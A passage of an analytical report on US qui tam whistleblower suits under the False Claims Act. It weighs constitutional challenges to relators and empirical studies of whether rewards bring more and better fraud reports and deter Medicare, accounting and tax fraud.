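The defendants cited *Morrison v. Olson*, in which the Supreme Court treated an independent counsel, a prosecutor appointed for a single investigation, as an officer. The Eleventh Circuit answered that a successor could take over the counsel's investigation and that the counsel was paid from a permanent public fund.

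Because a person must meet both parts of the test to be an officer, the court didn't decide whether relators exercise significant authority. It sent the case back to the district court to rule on the Vesting and Take Care Clauses, where the argument is about whether the president, through the Justice Department, has enough control over what relators do.

The Justice Department has ample formal control over qui tam suits, because it can take over a suit, block a settlement or, since *Polansky*, end the case almost at will. Opponents can reply that it rarely ends suits this way. Engstrom also found at least 261 cases in which the department told the court only that it was "not intervening at this time", which suggests that some suits go ahead without a full government review. A court that focuses on the department's legal authority will probably side with relators, since choosing not to dismiss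 a suit is also a decision, but a court that focuses on how the department uses that authority could side with opponents.

The Supreme Court may eventually have to decide whether the qui tam provisions are constitutional. In *Polansky*, Justice Thomas wrote in dissent that there are "substantial arguments" against them, and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett said that the Court should consider the question in an appropriate case. That makes three votes for hearing it, one short of the four needed. Defenders of the law can point to the first Congress, which passed statutes that let private informers sue.

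Every federal appeals court that has ruled on these challenges has rejected them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), but pending cases could change that. Janssen raised all three Article II arguments in its appeal, which the Third Circuit in Philadelphia heard in March 2026. The court then sent the case to a mediator, and a settlement would leave the arguments undecided. The Fifth Circuit upheld the law in 2001, but two of its judges called in 2025 for the court to reconsider, and a pending appeal, *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*, raises the issue. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and neighboring states, declined to reopen the question in January 2026.

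In September, Crowell & Moring thought the defendants in Zafirov's case would likely petition the Supreme Court. The defendants ordinarily have 90 days to file, though a request for rehearing or an extension would give them longer.

If relators lost in the end, insiders could still report fraud to the department, but they would depend on officials to bring the case, as SEC and IRS informants do. The constitutional objection doesn't apply to the SEC and IRS programs because officials bring those cases.

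## Whether larger rewards bring more and better reports

Reports of wrongdoing can rise quickly without any reward. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, opened 1,367 whistleblowing cases in 2014, 44% more than in 2013 and 142% more than in 2012, although it wasn't paying for information (Moore, 2015, *Cash incentives for whistleblowers make sense*). If it had started paying in 2013, the increase would have looked like an effect of the reward.

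US counts are no easier to interpret, because two people sent so many of the SEC's tips. A fair test needs a reward that rises for some potential whistleblowers and stays the same for others, for reasons unrelated to the amount of fraud. Researchers can rarely arrange this themselves, but it sometimes results from an outside event, which economists call a natural experiment.

### Court rulings that raised the payoff

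The 94 federal district courts belong to 12 circuits, and an appeals court's ruling binds only the district courts in its own circuit. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used this to study 5,138 qui tam suits filed from 1994 to 2012, which they took from Engstrom's list. They picked three decisions that let relators in one part of the country expect more money:

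- **Ninth Circuit, 1994.** *Killingsworth* limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in suits it had declined. Dey and colleagues count its effect only until 2001, when the same court opened triple damages to challenge as excessive fines.
- **Eighth Circuit, 2002.** *Larry Reed & Sons* let damages exceed the amount in the original complaint.
- **Seventh Circuit, 2007.** In a case against the health insurer Amerigroup, the court allowed penalties far larger than the damages, according to Dey and colleagues.

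They then compared the change in the affected courts with the change elsewhere. Suppose suits in Minnesota rose from 10 a year to 13 after the 2002 ruling, while suits in Ohio, which the ruling didn't cover, rose from 10 to 12. The estimated effect of the ruling would be one extra suit a year, because Minnesota would probably have gained the other two anyway.

| | Average per court and year | Change after a ruling | Change by a second method |
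|---|---|---|---|
| Suits filed | 2.9 | +6.9% | +10.7% |
| Length of the department's investigation | 409 days | +36.5% | +39.7% |
| Suits the department joined | 18.0% | +3.2 points | +5.2 points |
| Suits that settled | 18.5% | +3.0 points | +1.9 points |
| Suits by employees who had first reported internally | 16.5% | +1.3 points (not significant) | +0.1 points (not significant) |

The second method takes each ruling separately and compares the affected courts only with courts that none of the three rulings covered. The changes in intervention and settlement are in percentage points, although Dey and colleagues write them as percentages. The share of suits that settled rose from about 18.5% to 21.5%, a relative increase of about a sixth.

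### How firm the increase in suits is

An increase of 6.9% is small, about one extra suit per court every four or five years. It is also only weakly significant, since chance alone would produce a result that large between 5% and 10% of the time. The second method gives a larger and somewhat more certain estimate. Dey and colleagues also found no fall in suits elsewhere, so relators don't seem to have just moved their cases to friendlier courts.

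The three rulings are weaker evidence than they first appear. The data begin in 1994, the year of *Killingsworth*, so they include at most one year from before that ruling. For the western states, the comparison has to rely mainly on the years after 2001, when the advantage supposedly ended.

The Seventh Circuit may never have issued the Amerigroup ruling. A jury found against the company in 2006, the trial court ordered it to pay $334 million, and it appealed. But according to the Department of Justice's *Amerigroup Settles Federal & State Medicaid Fraud Claims for $225 Million* (2008), the company agreed to drop that appeal as part of the settlement. If so, the only judgment was the trial court's, which didn't bind any other court. News of the case might still have encouraged people nearby to sue, since the relator, a former employee named Cleveland Tyson, received $56.25 million. The mistake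 would leave the study with two real rulings, but it may not change the results much, because the seven courts in that circuit account for only about a sixth of the affected observations.

### Whether the extra suits were better

Dey and colleagues treat longer investigations as a sign of better information, reasoning that the department can drop a worthless suit quickly but needs time to build a strong one. Heese and colleagues did find that the department spends longer on cases it is more likely to win, but also on cases with more money at stake. The rulings raised the money at stake, so the department had a reason to investigate longer even if the evidence was no better.

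The way Dey and colleagues measured length raises a more basic doubt. They averaged over every court in every year, including the quarter or more of court-years in which nobody filed a suit, and they seem to have entered those as investigations of zero days. On the logarithmic scale they used, going from zero to 400 days adds about 6 units, while going from 400 to 500 days adds only 0.2. If the rulings led to a suit in six of every hundred courts that year, all of which would otherwise have had none, the average would rise by about 0.36, almost exactly the reported 36.5%, without any investigation lasting longer.

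The same zeros could account for about half of the rise in settlements. A court with no suits counts as having a settlement rate of 0%, so the average rises when a court gets its first suit, even if that suit is no better than any other.

The rise in interventions may also come from the department's own response to *Killingsworth*, a response Engstrom had found in the western states. Dey and colleagues tried to rule out a change in the department's behavior by looking at fraud cases it brought without a relator, and found much smaller effects. But *Killingsworth* changed the department's position only in private suits, so the cases the department brought itself wouldn't show the change.

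The extra suits probably can't explain the whole improvement. If 100 suits once produced 18 or 19 settlements, 107 suits at the new rate would produce 23. To account for the difference, four or five of the seven extra suits would have to settle, or around 65%, when about a quarter of suits normally do. Either the rulings also helped suits that relators would have filed anyway, or the averages exaggerate the gain.

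The results are still hard to reconcile with a surge of worthless suits. If all seven extra suits had been worthless, the settlement rate would have fallen by about one percentage point, but it rose under either method. This is reasonable evidence that somewhat larger rewards don't make the average suit worse, and much weaker evidence that they make it better.

Dey and colleagues seem to have become more confident over time that rewards don't trigger many meritless allegations. In the 2019 version of their paper, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos noted that only 30% of suits settled and said this raised the concern that many allegations were meritless. The settlement rate hardly changed between versions, but in the 2021 paper they reject the concern because of the comparison between courts.

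### Reporting to the company first

Critics of rewards also fear that employees will go straight to the government without giving their employer a chance to fix the problem. Among the employees whose court papers Dey and colleagues could read, 54% had reported internally first, and the rulings didn't detectably change this. The estimate allows for a fall of at most 1.5 points, but from an average of 16.5%, which is lower than 54% again because of the courts with no suits. Relative to 54%, a fall of about five points is still possible.

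Suits settled slightly more often when the employee had skipped the internal report (31% compared with 25%), so going straight to court isn't a sign of a weak case. Employees who reported internally mostly told a supervisor or top management, and only about 2% of internal reports went through a hotline.

The data don't include complaints that companies resolved, because those employees never sued. This matters for Iwasaki's prediction that very large rewards would make people stay quiet at work and save their information for the government. The rulings studied here also made only modest changes to an already large reward, so they don't test that prediction.

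### What relators lose and what they can expect

Of the 897 employees who had reported internally, 505 (56%) said in their court papers that their employer had fired them. The paper's figure is 37% because it counts firings as a share of all the reactions the employees listed. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and an employee who proves retaliation can win damages.

Dey and colleagues used a professional networking site to trace the later careers of 89 whistleblowers from public companies. On average, they started their next job after 1.1 years. The new job was as good as the old one or better for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. People whose careers had collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile, so outcomes for whistleblowers overall could be worse.

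The researchers then matched 86 of them with a colleague of similar age who had done a similar job at the same company. They had no pay records, so they used public records to find where people lived and compared the median incomes of those neighborhoods. The whistleblowers' neighborhoods had incomes 7.3% lower than their colleagues' in the first year and 8.6% lower (about $6,500 a year) over ten years. Whistleblowers were also more likely to face a court judgment or a lien (a legal claim on their property), especially in the first year, but not more likely to divorce, go bankrupt or get a criminal record.

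Neighborhood income is a crude measure. It misses someone who loses half their salary but keeps the house, and it records a loss for someone who moves to a cheaper town on the same pay. The sample of 86 pairs is also small. A colleague who stayed silent may have known nothing about the fraud or had a different temperament from the whistleblower.

Dey and colleagues compare this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000. They multiplied an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and an award share of 20%. At $6,500 a year, the lost income would take more than 21 years to reach that amount.

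The true average is probably much higher. The $3.8 million already includes courts and years with no settlements, so multiplying it by the chance of settling counts the failures twice. The 5,138 suits in the whole sample recovered $18.3 billion, or about $3.6 million per suit, won or lost. A 20% share of that is about $710,000, which relators divide among themselves and their lawyers.

Neither figure is typical. A few enormous cases pull up the average, and roughly three suits in four pay nothing. Relators in those suits lose income and get no reward, and those who win wait about four years on average. So the program more than compensates whistleblowers as a group but leaves most of them worse off, and a cautious employee may notice mainly the losses.

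### State laws that doubled some rewards

If the average relator comes out ahead, money may not be the main thing keeping others from suing. Nguyen and Perez (2018), in *Privatizing Plaintiffs*, argue that many potential relators can't prove what they suspect. A nurse may see one odd bill, while the government can use computers to find a doctor whose office approved home care for 11,000 Medicare patients through more than 500 agencies.

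They tested this on Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund together. A relator ordinarily gets a share of only the federal money, so in a state that pays half of Medicaid's costs, a 20% award is 10% of the total recovery. If the state passes its own false claims law with a reward, the relator also gets 20% of the state's half, doubling the payment. A 2006 federal law gave states a larger share of recoveries if they passed such laws, and many did.

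Nguyen and Perez found no significant rise in health care suits between 2004 and 2016 in the states that added rewards, after allowing for differences such as public interest in whistleblowing. The department was also no more or less likely to join suits there. They concluded that a lack of incentives wasn't what held people back.

Their numbers are less conclusive than that. The best estimate is that rewards added 0.067 suits per million residents a year, on an average of 0.23, an increase of 29%. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of 11% to a rise of 69%. That range includes the 6.9% that Dey and colleagues found, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The sample behind the 29% estimate was too small to detect an effect of 6.9%.

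Their evidence on quality is weaker still, because the department gave them data only on suits that ended in a settlement. If state rewards had brought in hundreds of worthless suits, none would appear in the data. Dey and colleagues include failed suits, so their study is the better guide to quality. It also has the better natural experiment, because states chose whether to pass these laws, and a state worried about fraud might pass one just as suits are rising for other reasons.

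Nguyen and Perez found that settled cases took about 27% longer in states with rewards, and they read this as a heavier use of public resources. Dey and colleagues saw longer cases as a sign of valuable information. Case length alone can't show which reading is right. The increase was also no longer statistically significant when Nguyen and Perez compared each state only with its own past.

They also found that state Medicaid fraud units opened about 29% fewer civil cases after states raised their fraud penalties and, with them, the amount a relator can win. The court study has no comparable finding. If relators partly replace public investigators, a count of extra private suits overstates the gain in enforcement.

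### Who exposes large corporate frauds

Another way to look for the effect of rewards is to look at who exposed known frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) did this for 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify the person or organization that first exposed it.

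Someone other than the company's own management exposed 152 cases. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short-sellers exposed about 14%, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC only 7%.

Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and a qui tam suit is often possible, compared with 14% in all other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards, which averaged $46.7 million in the three successful suits that had already settled. The difference remained when they controlled for how heavily each industry is regulated and how many layers of management its companies have.

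The comparison supports the idea that very large rewards bring insiders forward, but the percentages imply that employees exposed fewer than ten of the health care frauds. Health care may also differ in ways that the study didn't measure. Ordinary staff handle the records of billing fraud every day, while a few executives can hide an accounting fraud. But the "other industries" include defense contractors, whose employees can also bring qui tam suits, which would make the measured gap too small.

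Dyck and colleagues also checked whether health care had more frivolous cases and found that it had fewer. This test is indirect because it counts shareholder lawsuits that courts dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, and most of those had nothing to do with a paid whistleblower.

They found no sign that the retaliation protection Congress gave employees of public companies in 2002 led more of them to expose fraud. The sample included only 27 employee whistleblowers, so they could have missed a moderate effect. But the result fits the idea that protection without a reward isn't enough for many people.

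### The argument in Britain

After a parliamentary commission on banking asked them to consider whistleblower rewards, British regulators looked at the US programs in 2014 and decided against copying them. The FCA and the Bank of England's regulatory arm said there was "no empirical evidence" that the US system raised the number or quality of reports in financial services, as quoted in Financial Planning Today's *Whistleblowers shouldn't get more money for speaking out says FCA*. They also worried about cost, malicious reports and employees entrapping colleagues for a reward, according to IR Magazine's *UK regulators recommend against creating whistleblower rewards program* (2014). They added that rewards could undermine companies' own reporting channels, in the FCA's *Financial incentives for whistleblowers* (2014).

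The regulators were judging a young program, and pointed out that "no more than a handful" of people had been paid since 2010, according to Pinsent Masons. By the end of 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to the law firm Ashurst. The complaint that hardly anyone gets paid therefore no longer holds, but these figures don't show that the awards led people to report. There is stronger evidence against the concern about internal channels, at least for qui tam suits, because the study of court rulings found no fall in internal reporting.

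Ten years later, Lockhart (2024) reviewed reward programs in the US and Canada and interviewed whistleblowers, lawyers and academics for *The Inside Track*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security research institute. Lockhart concludes that rewards bring law enforcement more information it can act on, strengthen companies' compliance efforts and deter crime, and proposes a pilot scheme. Lockhart adds that rewards work only as part of a wider system that protects and compensates all whistleblowers, including those who never win an award. Some of the interviewees practice whistleblower law and have a financial interest in reward programs.

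Nick Ephgrave, then head of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud in the UK, was "squarely behind" a reward scheme, according to TLT's *Adopting a system of financial rewards for whistleblowers in the UK*. The whistleblowing charity Protect is less enthusiastic. It points out that rewards make sense only where an agency collects large fines, and that the question of a reward never comes up for most people who call its advice line.

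Comparing Britain with the US can't show whether larger rewards bring more and better reports, because the countries also differ in the size of their fines, their legal fees and their enforcement budgets. A change within one country is more useful, and Britain made one in November 2025, when its tax authority started offering larger rewards in big cases. Its earlier, little-known scheme reportedly paid out £509,000 in 2023. A year is too short to judge the results if the new scheme's cases take as long as the IRS's. But it covers only large cases, so researchers could eventually compare tips about large and small tax debts before and after it began. If only tips about large debts increase, the larger reward is the most likely reason. For this comparison, the tax authority would need to publish how many tips of each kind it receives and how many turn out to be useful.

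## Whether paid reports deter fraud

Larger payoffs probably bring a few more qui tam suits, but the government gains much more if companies stop cheating because they expect someone to report them. Specific deterrence is a fall in the kind of fraud that a case exposed, for example when hospitals drop a billing trick after another hospital pays a settlement over it. General deterrence is a fall in other fraud because people are more afraid of being reported. The Medicare studies measure specific deterrence, while the studies of company accounts and state taxes come closer to measuring general deterrence.

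### Why detected fraud is a poor measure

Rewards can change both how much fraud companies commit and the share the government catches, so the number of frauds caught each year can't show by itself whether rewards deter fraud. Suppose companies commit 1,000 frauds a year and the government catches 10% of them. If rewards cut fraud to 800 and raised the share caught to 20%, the government would catch 160 frauds, up from 100.

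| | Frauds committed | Share caught | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewards | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Rewards deter some fraud | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| Rewards deter most fraud | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Rewards deter nothing, and the agency loses staff | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |

The number of cases can rise while fraud falls, and a drop in cases could mean either that most fraud has stopped or that nobody is looking for it. The record False Claims Act total in fiscal 2025 is just as ambiguous.

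Researchers measure deterrence by tracking data that fraud affects whether or not anyone catches it. Medicare records the bills it pays, so a drop in suspicious billing is visible even if no hospital admits fraud. Company accounts contain warning signs of manipulation. These measures also change for reasons unrelated to fraud, so the findings depend on estimates of what would have happened without paid reports.

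Another approach is to estimate the undetected fraud directly. Federal strike forces prosecuted fraudulent home health agencies in nine court districts. In *Medicare Home Health Fraud*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026) estimated which agencies elsewhere would have faced prosecution if a strike force had been there. They concluded that fraudulent agencies billed about $520 million in 2008, or 3.4% of Medicare's spending on home health care. About a third of this billing was in districts without a strike force. The estimate leaves out any fraud that a strike force would have missed.

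### Four groups of Medicare suits

Leder-Luis's Medicare study, published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, is the most detailed attempt to estimate in dollars how much fraud qui tam suits deter. The Justice Department's data listed 3,269 health care suits but not what the relators had alleged. Leder-Luis therefore collected 325 press releases, kept the 170 that might be traceable in Medicare's records, and sorted them into 54 groups with similar allegations. The study covers the four groups that had settlements of more than $100 million and could be identified in the billing data. These groups include hundreds of defendants, whose settlements make up about 7% of all the money from health care suits.

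For each group, Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued, using a synthetic control, which is a weighted blend of other spending that the suits didn't affect. Suppose Medicare spent $40 million, $50 million and $60 million on a suspect procedure in the three years before a suit, and $30 million in the year after. Over the same four years, it spent $30 million, $40 million, $50 million and $60 million on one other procedure, and $50 million, $60 million, $70 million and $80 million on another. An equal blend of the two matches spending on the suspect procedure in each year before the suit and reaches $70 million in the year after. The estimated saving for that year is the $40 million difference between the blend and what Medicare spent on the suspect procedure.

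Spending on suspect procedures often grows so fast that spending on no other procedure grew the same way at the same time. Leder-Luis therefore shifted the comparison procedures in time, so that one with a similar rise three years earlier could be moved forward to match. Many of the comparison procedures given heavy weight later led to fraud cases of their own. Leder-Luis treats this as a strength, because it suggests how suspect spending grows when nobody challenges it.

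The savings cover the five years after the first suit in each group. Leder-Luis discounts them at 10% a year, so a dollar saved at the end of the fifth year counts as about 61 cents.

| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated savings over five years | Savings per settlement dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated extra payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion | $18.92 |
| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
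| Needless overnight stays for spine surgery | $214 million | $281 million | $1.31 |
| Needless hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.2 billion | $7.09 |
| Total | $1.91 billion | $18.9 billion | $9.90 |

The four ratios average 6.8 when each group has equal weight. Dividing total savings by total settlements gives 9.9.

After the suits, spending on Botox rose slightly more than spending in its comparison group. About two months after the manufacturer settled, the Food and Drug Administration approved Botox for migraine, which was close to the use the relators had complained about. The approval left little future fraud for the suits to prevent.

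### The spine surgery case

Kyphoplasty repairs a fractured vertebra with bone cement injected through the skin. Most patients don't need to stay in the hospital, but Medicare paid hospitals $6,000–11,000 for an inpatient stay and $500–2,000 for an outpatient procedure. In December 2005 whistleblowers sued Kyphon, which made the surgical kit, alleging that it had urged hospitals to keep patients overnight. This earned the hospitals more and let Kyphon charge more for the kit, according to the suit. Kyphon settled for $75 million in 2008 without admitting guilt, and 140 hospitals later settled.

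Leder-Luis measured monthly spending on short stays in the relevant spine billing categories at all hospitals, including those that nobody sued. The comparison was a weighted average of spending on short stays in other categories, with 43% of the weight on inpatient rehabilitation. Over five years, Medicare spent $538.9 million less on the spine stays than this average predicted. But patients still had the surgery, and outpatient spending on spine procedures was $257.8 million above its own comparison, leaving a net saving of $281.1 million.

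To see whether chance could explain the result, Leder-Luis repeated the calculation for each comparison category as if someone had sued over it. The fall in spending on spine stays was larger than the change in 26 of 30 categories. In the other four, spending fell at least as much without any suit, so the fall in inpatient spending isn't conclusive by itself. The rise in outpatient spending was larger than the change in 14 of its 15 comparison categories, and the two changes together are what we would expect if the relators were right.

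Leder-Luis found no evidence that the switch to outpatient surgery harmed patients. An earlier draft reported a modest improvement in their health, but the published version does not.

### How much the suits saved

About 92% of the $18.9 billion comes from "outlier" payments, which Medicare adds to its usual fixed payment for a diagnosis when a patient's care costs far more than usual. Hospitals could collect more of these payments by manipulating their past cost figures. In November 2002 a suit accused Tenet Healthcare, a large hospital company, of doing so, and Tenet eventually paid $788 million. Medicare was then spending about $500 million a month on outlier payments to all hospitals, and that amount soon fell by more than half.

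Medicare may have stopped much of the abuse itself. Leder-Luis writes that hospitals exploited the formula in force before 2004, which suggests that Medicare changed it little more than a year after the Tenet suit. A new formula would reduce payments at every hospital, even those that did not fear whistleblowers. If the suit prompted the change, the relator deserves some credit for the savings, but they would be evidence more of the value of the relator's information than of deterrence through fear of being reported. Crediting the suits with half of the outlier savings would cut the total to about $10 billion.

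The statistical check is also weaker here than it looks. Outlier payments fell by more than any comparison series changed, but Leder-Luis names only five comparisons, all broad categories of Medicare spending. With six series in total, outlier payments would show the largest change by chance one time in six.

The total also depends on how fast spending would have grown without the suits. The four groups saved $5.56 billion if it would have stayed flat, and $13.7 billion if it would have kept rising in a straight line. A version of the synthetic control that removes monthly changes common to all the spending gives $27.6 billion. Even the lowest figure is almost three times the settlements, so the suits probably saved Medicare more than they recovered, unless the formula change accounts for most of the fall. The three groups other than the outlier cases saved about $1.5 billion on $987 million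 of settlements, or roughly $1.50 per dollar of settlements.

Leder-Luis and Malani classify the outlier scheme as billing fraud that did not change patients' care, so most of the savings only moved money from hospitals back to taxpayers. The suits over spine surgery and unnecessary admissions also freed up hospital beds and staff.

These ratios also can't be generalized to all False Claims Act suits. Leder-Luis chose the largest successful groups, while almost two-thirds of health care suits recover nothing and presumably deter less. Small successful suits could have higher or lower ratios, since stopping a small fraud that would have lasted for years can save more than the size of its settlement would indicate.

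### The cost of the suits

Leder-Luis estimates that health care whistleblower suits cost the federal government at most $108.5 million in 2018: $99.1 million for the Justice Department, $7.1 million for the health department's inspector general and $2.3 million for the courts. The Justice Department figure is a deliberate overestimate because it includes the FBI's work on criminal cases that had no relator. Even at $108.5 million every year from 1987 to 2018, the total would be about $3.5 billion, less than the lowest estimate of savings from the four groups.

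Private legal costs are harder to estimate. Leder-Luis suggests they were about $109 million for the suits filed in 2018, based on a survey of malpractice suit costs. A case against a chain of 100 hospitals probably costs far more than a malpractice suit, so the real figure could be several times higher. The study also doesn't count what companies spend on compliance.

The study compares Medicare's spending after these suits with what it would have been without them, but it doesn't compare the United States with a country that has no qui tam law. Without relators, government auditors might have found some of the same frauds later, and Leder-Luis acknowledges that automated checks of Medicare's data could probably detect some fraud. The study also doesn't separate the effect of paying relators from the effect of suing. A case that the Justice Department started on its own might deter other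 hospitals just as much.

### Whether the forgone care was wasteful

Hospitals that settle don't necessarily admit wrongdoing, and some of the measured savings could come from cutting care that patients needed. A hospital that fears a suit might harm patients by sending them home too early.

*Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Howard and Leder-Luis (2026), tests whether paid reports deter fraud by studying suits that accused hospitals of admitting too many Medicare patients from the emergency department. Emergency doctors decide many borderline cases, and accused hospitals often say they were using medical judgment. But Penn LDI's *For-Profit Hospitals Admit at Higher Rates from Emergency Departments than Nonprofits* describes evidence of software that made admitting a patient easier than discharging one, and of hospitals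 that pressured or fired doctors who missed admission targets. It also reports that the researchers Howard and David suggested hospitals may have settled for strategic reasons rather than because they were guilty.

*Fighting Health Care Fraud*, a talk by Leder-Luis (2026) at a government health policy forum, gives the detailed results. Leder-Luis now works for the White House's anti-fraud task force, though the talk presents the findings as research. The paper by Howard and Leder-Luis covers eight hospital systems, with 205 hospitals, that paid $476 million in settlements between 2005 and 2017. It uses data on 238 million emergency visits to compare changes at these hospitals with changes at similar hospitals that faced no suit.

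| Outcome for Medicare emergency patients | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to the hospital | −3.58 percentage points | −9.7% |
| Medicare spending over the next 90 days | −$380 per patient | −3.9% |
| Died within 30 days | −0.13 percentage points | −2.3% |
| Returned to an emergency department within 30 days | Not reported | +3.4% |

The share of patients admitted fell from about 37% to 33%. If the entire saving came from avoided admissions, each one saved Medicare about $10,600. Deaths fell slightly rather than rising when hospitals stopped making the extra admissions, which is good evidence that most of the forgone care was unnecessary.

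The evidence can't rule out harm to a few patients. If one in every 100 people whom the hospitals no longer admitted had died as a result, the death rate would have risen by less than 0.04 percentage points, and a fall of 0.13 points could easily hide that. Deaths are also a crude measure of harm, since a patient sent home too early may suffer but recover. Leder-Luis explains the increase in return visits as mechanical, because only patients who have gone home can return to the emergency department. Some may also have come back because they went home too soon.

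The paper estimates savings of $1.3 billion over five years, or about $2.70 per settlement dollar. The earlier study found $7.09 per settlement dollar for a smaller set of admission cases. Total savings were similar in both studies, but the later one includes almost three times as much settlement money. This ratio can vary greatly with the choice of cases and method, which is another reason not to rely on the average of 6.8.

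Care that breaks Medicare's rules isn't always wasteful. Medicare covers hospice care for patients whom doctors expect to die within six months, and NBER's *Assessing the Impact of The False Claims Act on Healthcare Delivery* describes suits against hospices that admitted ineligible patients. But *Dying or Lying?* (2025), a study of for-profit hospices by Leder-Luis and three colleagues, suggests that hospice care saves Medicare a lot of money. A suit that deters a hospice from admitting an ineligible patient could therefore increase Medicare's total spending if the patient goes to a hospital instead.

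### Ambulance companies that suits didn't deter

Medicare pays for ambulance rides to dialysis for patients who can't travel safely by other means. In the early 2000s, criminal groups in Philadelphia began offering these rides to patients who didn't need them, sometimes along with cash. Medicare paid about $500 for a round trip, so one patient who had dialysis three times a week could bring in about $78,000 a year.

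*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) compares lawsuits with a rule that a doctor's justification had to be approved before Medicare would pay. The government introduced the suits and the rule in different places at different times, so the paper could compare affected areas with those not yet affected. Leder-Luis, a co-author, reports that 26 civil cases had no measurable effect on spending, while criminal cases reduced it by about 20% and the approval rule reduced it by 68% without harming patients. The civil cases may not all have come from relators, so this is a test of civil enforcement in general.

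More than 3,000 companies provided the ambulance rides, and the government prosecuted only about 100 of them. Many owned little more than an ambulance. They could close when they received a civil penalty, and some reopened under a relative's name. In the economic models, a sanction deters fraud only if it costs the company more than the fraud earns, and a company with few assets can't pay that much. Hospitals and drug companies have assets and legitimate business, and they stay open after a settlement. Leder-Luis therefore recommends whistleblower suits for fraud by large firms and payment controls for fraud spread among many small ones.

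### Accounting fraud after Dodd-Frank

The SEC program is hard to study for different reasons. Berger and Lee point out that Dodd-Frank applied to all US public companies at almost the same time, so it left no obvious comparison group. Congress also passed the law just after a financial crisis, when company accounts were changing for many other reasons.

In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) used companies already exposed to state whistleblower rewards as a comparison group. Before Dodd-Frank, 17 states had false claims acts that could reward someone for reporting securities fraud at a company whose shares the state's pension fund held. Managers of those companies already had some reason to fear a paid whistleblower. For other companies, Dodd-Frank was the first such threat, so it should have changed their behavior more.

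The estimated effect of Dodd-Frank is the extra fall in fraud risk at companies new to the threat of paid reports, compared with companies that already faced it under state laws. As in the study of court rulings, this comparison removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the economic recovery. If the federal rewards also deterred fraud at companies already covered by state laws, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

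Berger and Lee couldn't observe undetected fraud, so they used the F-score, a formula that estimates the risk of accounting misstatement from a company's published figures. It draws on the company's performance, outside financing and the quality of its accruals, which are income and costs recorded before or after the cash changes hands. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger works, the study covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. The study found that the whistleblower provision reduced the likelihood of fraud by 12–22%, depending on the method, with no significant change in audit fees.

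An earlier version of the design, in Lee's doctoral dissertation, gave a smaller number. It followed states as they adopted these laws between 1987 and 2010, and found that exposure to one reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. Wiedman and Zhu also found evidence of deterrence, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). They looked for accruals that a company's cash flows, revenue and physical assets couldn't explain. Managers can use accruals to make a bad year look better, so large unexplained ones are a warning sign.

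All these measures are signs of possible fraud, and a company's score can also fall because it needed less outside money or its business changed. This matters for Berger and Lee's comparison, because pension funds probably hold larger, more established companies, which may have recovered from the crisis differently. Managers might also have switched to manipulation that the formula doesn't detect. It isn't clear how many managers in 2009 knew that a state pension fund's shareholding exposed them to paid whistleblowers. If few did, managers in the two groups saw much the same threat before Dodd-Frank, and something else may explain why their scores diverged.

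Dodd-Frank introduced rewards and strengthened retaliation protection at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. The SEC had made few awards by 2014, so managers who changed their behavior were responding more to what might happen than to a record of large payments. The evidence for general deterrence is encouraging, but a 12–22% fall in a risk score is much less certain evidence than a fall in Medicare bills.

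### Tax avoidance in New York

The federal tax rewards of 2006, like Dodd-Frank, are hard to evaluate because they applied to the whole country at once. New York offers a better test. The federal False Claims Act excludes tax, but in 2010 New York extended its own version to cover people who report corporate income tax fraud.

*The Deterrence Effects of Tax Whistleblower Laws* compares companies exposed to New York's law with others in neighboring states and finds that the law reduced state tax avoidance. The effect was stronger at companies that granted employees fewer stock options, possibly because employees with options lose money if a tax case hurts the share price and so have less to gain from reporting. If so, a company can weaken a reward program by giving its employees a financial stake in the company.

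Tax avoidance includes legal ways of paying less tax, so the study doesn't show how much illegal evasion fell. Companies may have given up lawful tax planning because they feared the cost of defending it.

Companies with little business in New York also cut their number of establishments there, while those with a large presence didn't, according to Blumberg in *Protecting Tax Whistleblowers Pays Off*. Venkat, one of the researchers, thinks the extra tax from companies that stayed probably makes up for the loss. Venkat also says employees who report are fired "fairly often, even though that's illegal".

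## Laboratory experiments and whistleblowers' own accounts

Court files and company accounts record what people did but rarely why. Motives matter for a reward program because pay may bring in people who would otherwise keep quiet, put off people who would have reported out of conscience, or tempt someone to make things up. Researchers study motives through experiments, in which they control the reward, and through interviews with people who reported real wrongdoing.

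### A workplace in a laboratory

In a typical experiment, one player can earn more by harming others. A second player finds out and can pay a small sum to report it, which lets someone punish the offender. The researchers compare sessions that offer a reward for reporting with sessions that don't. Because they set up the wrongdoing, they also see the offenses that nobody reports, which no agency can do.

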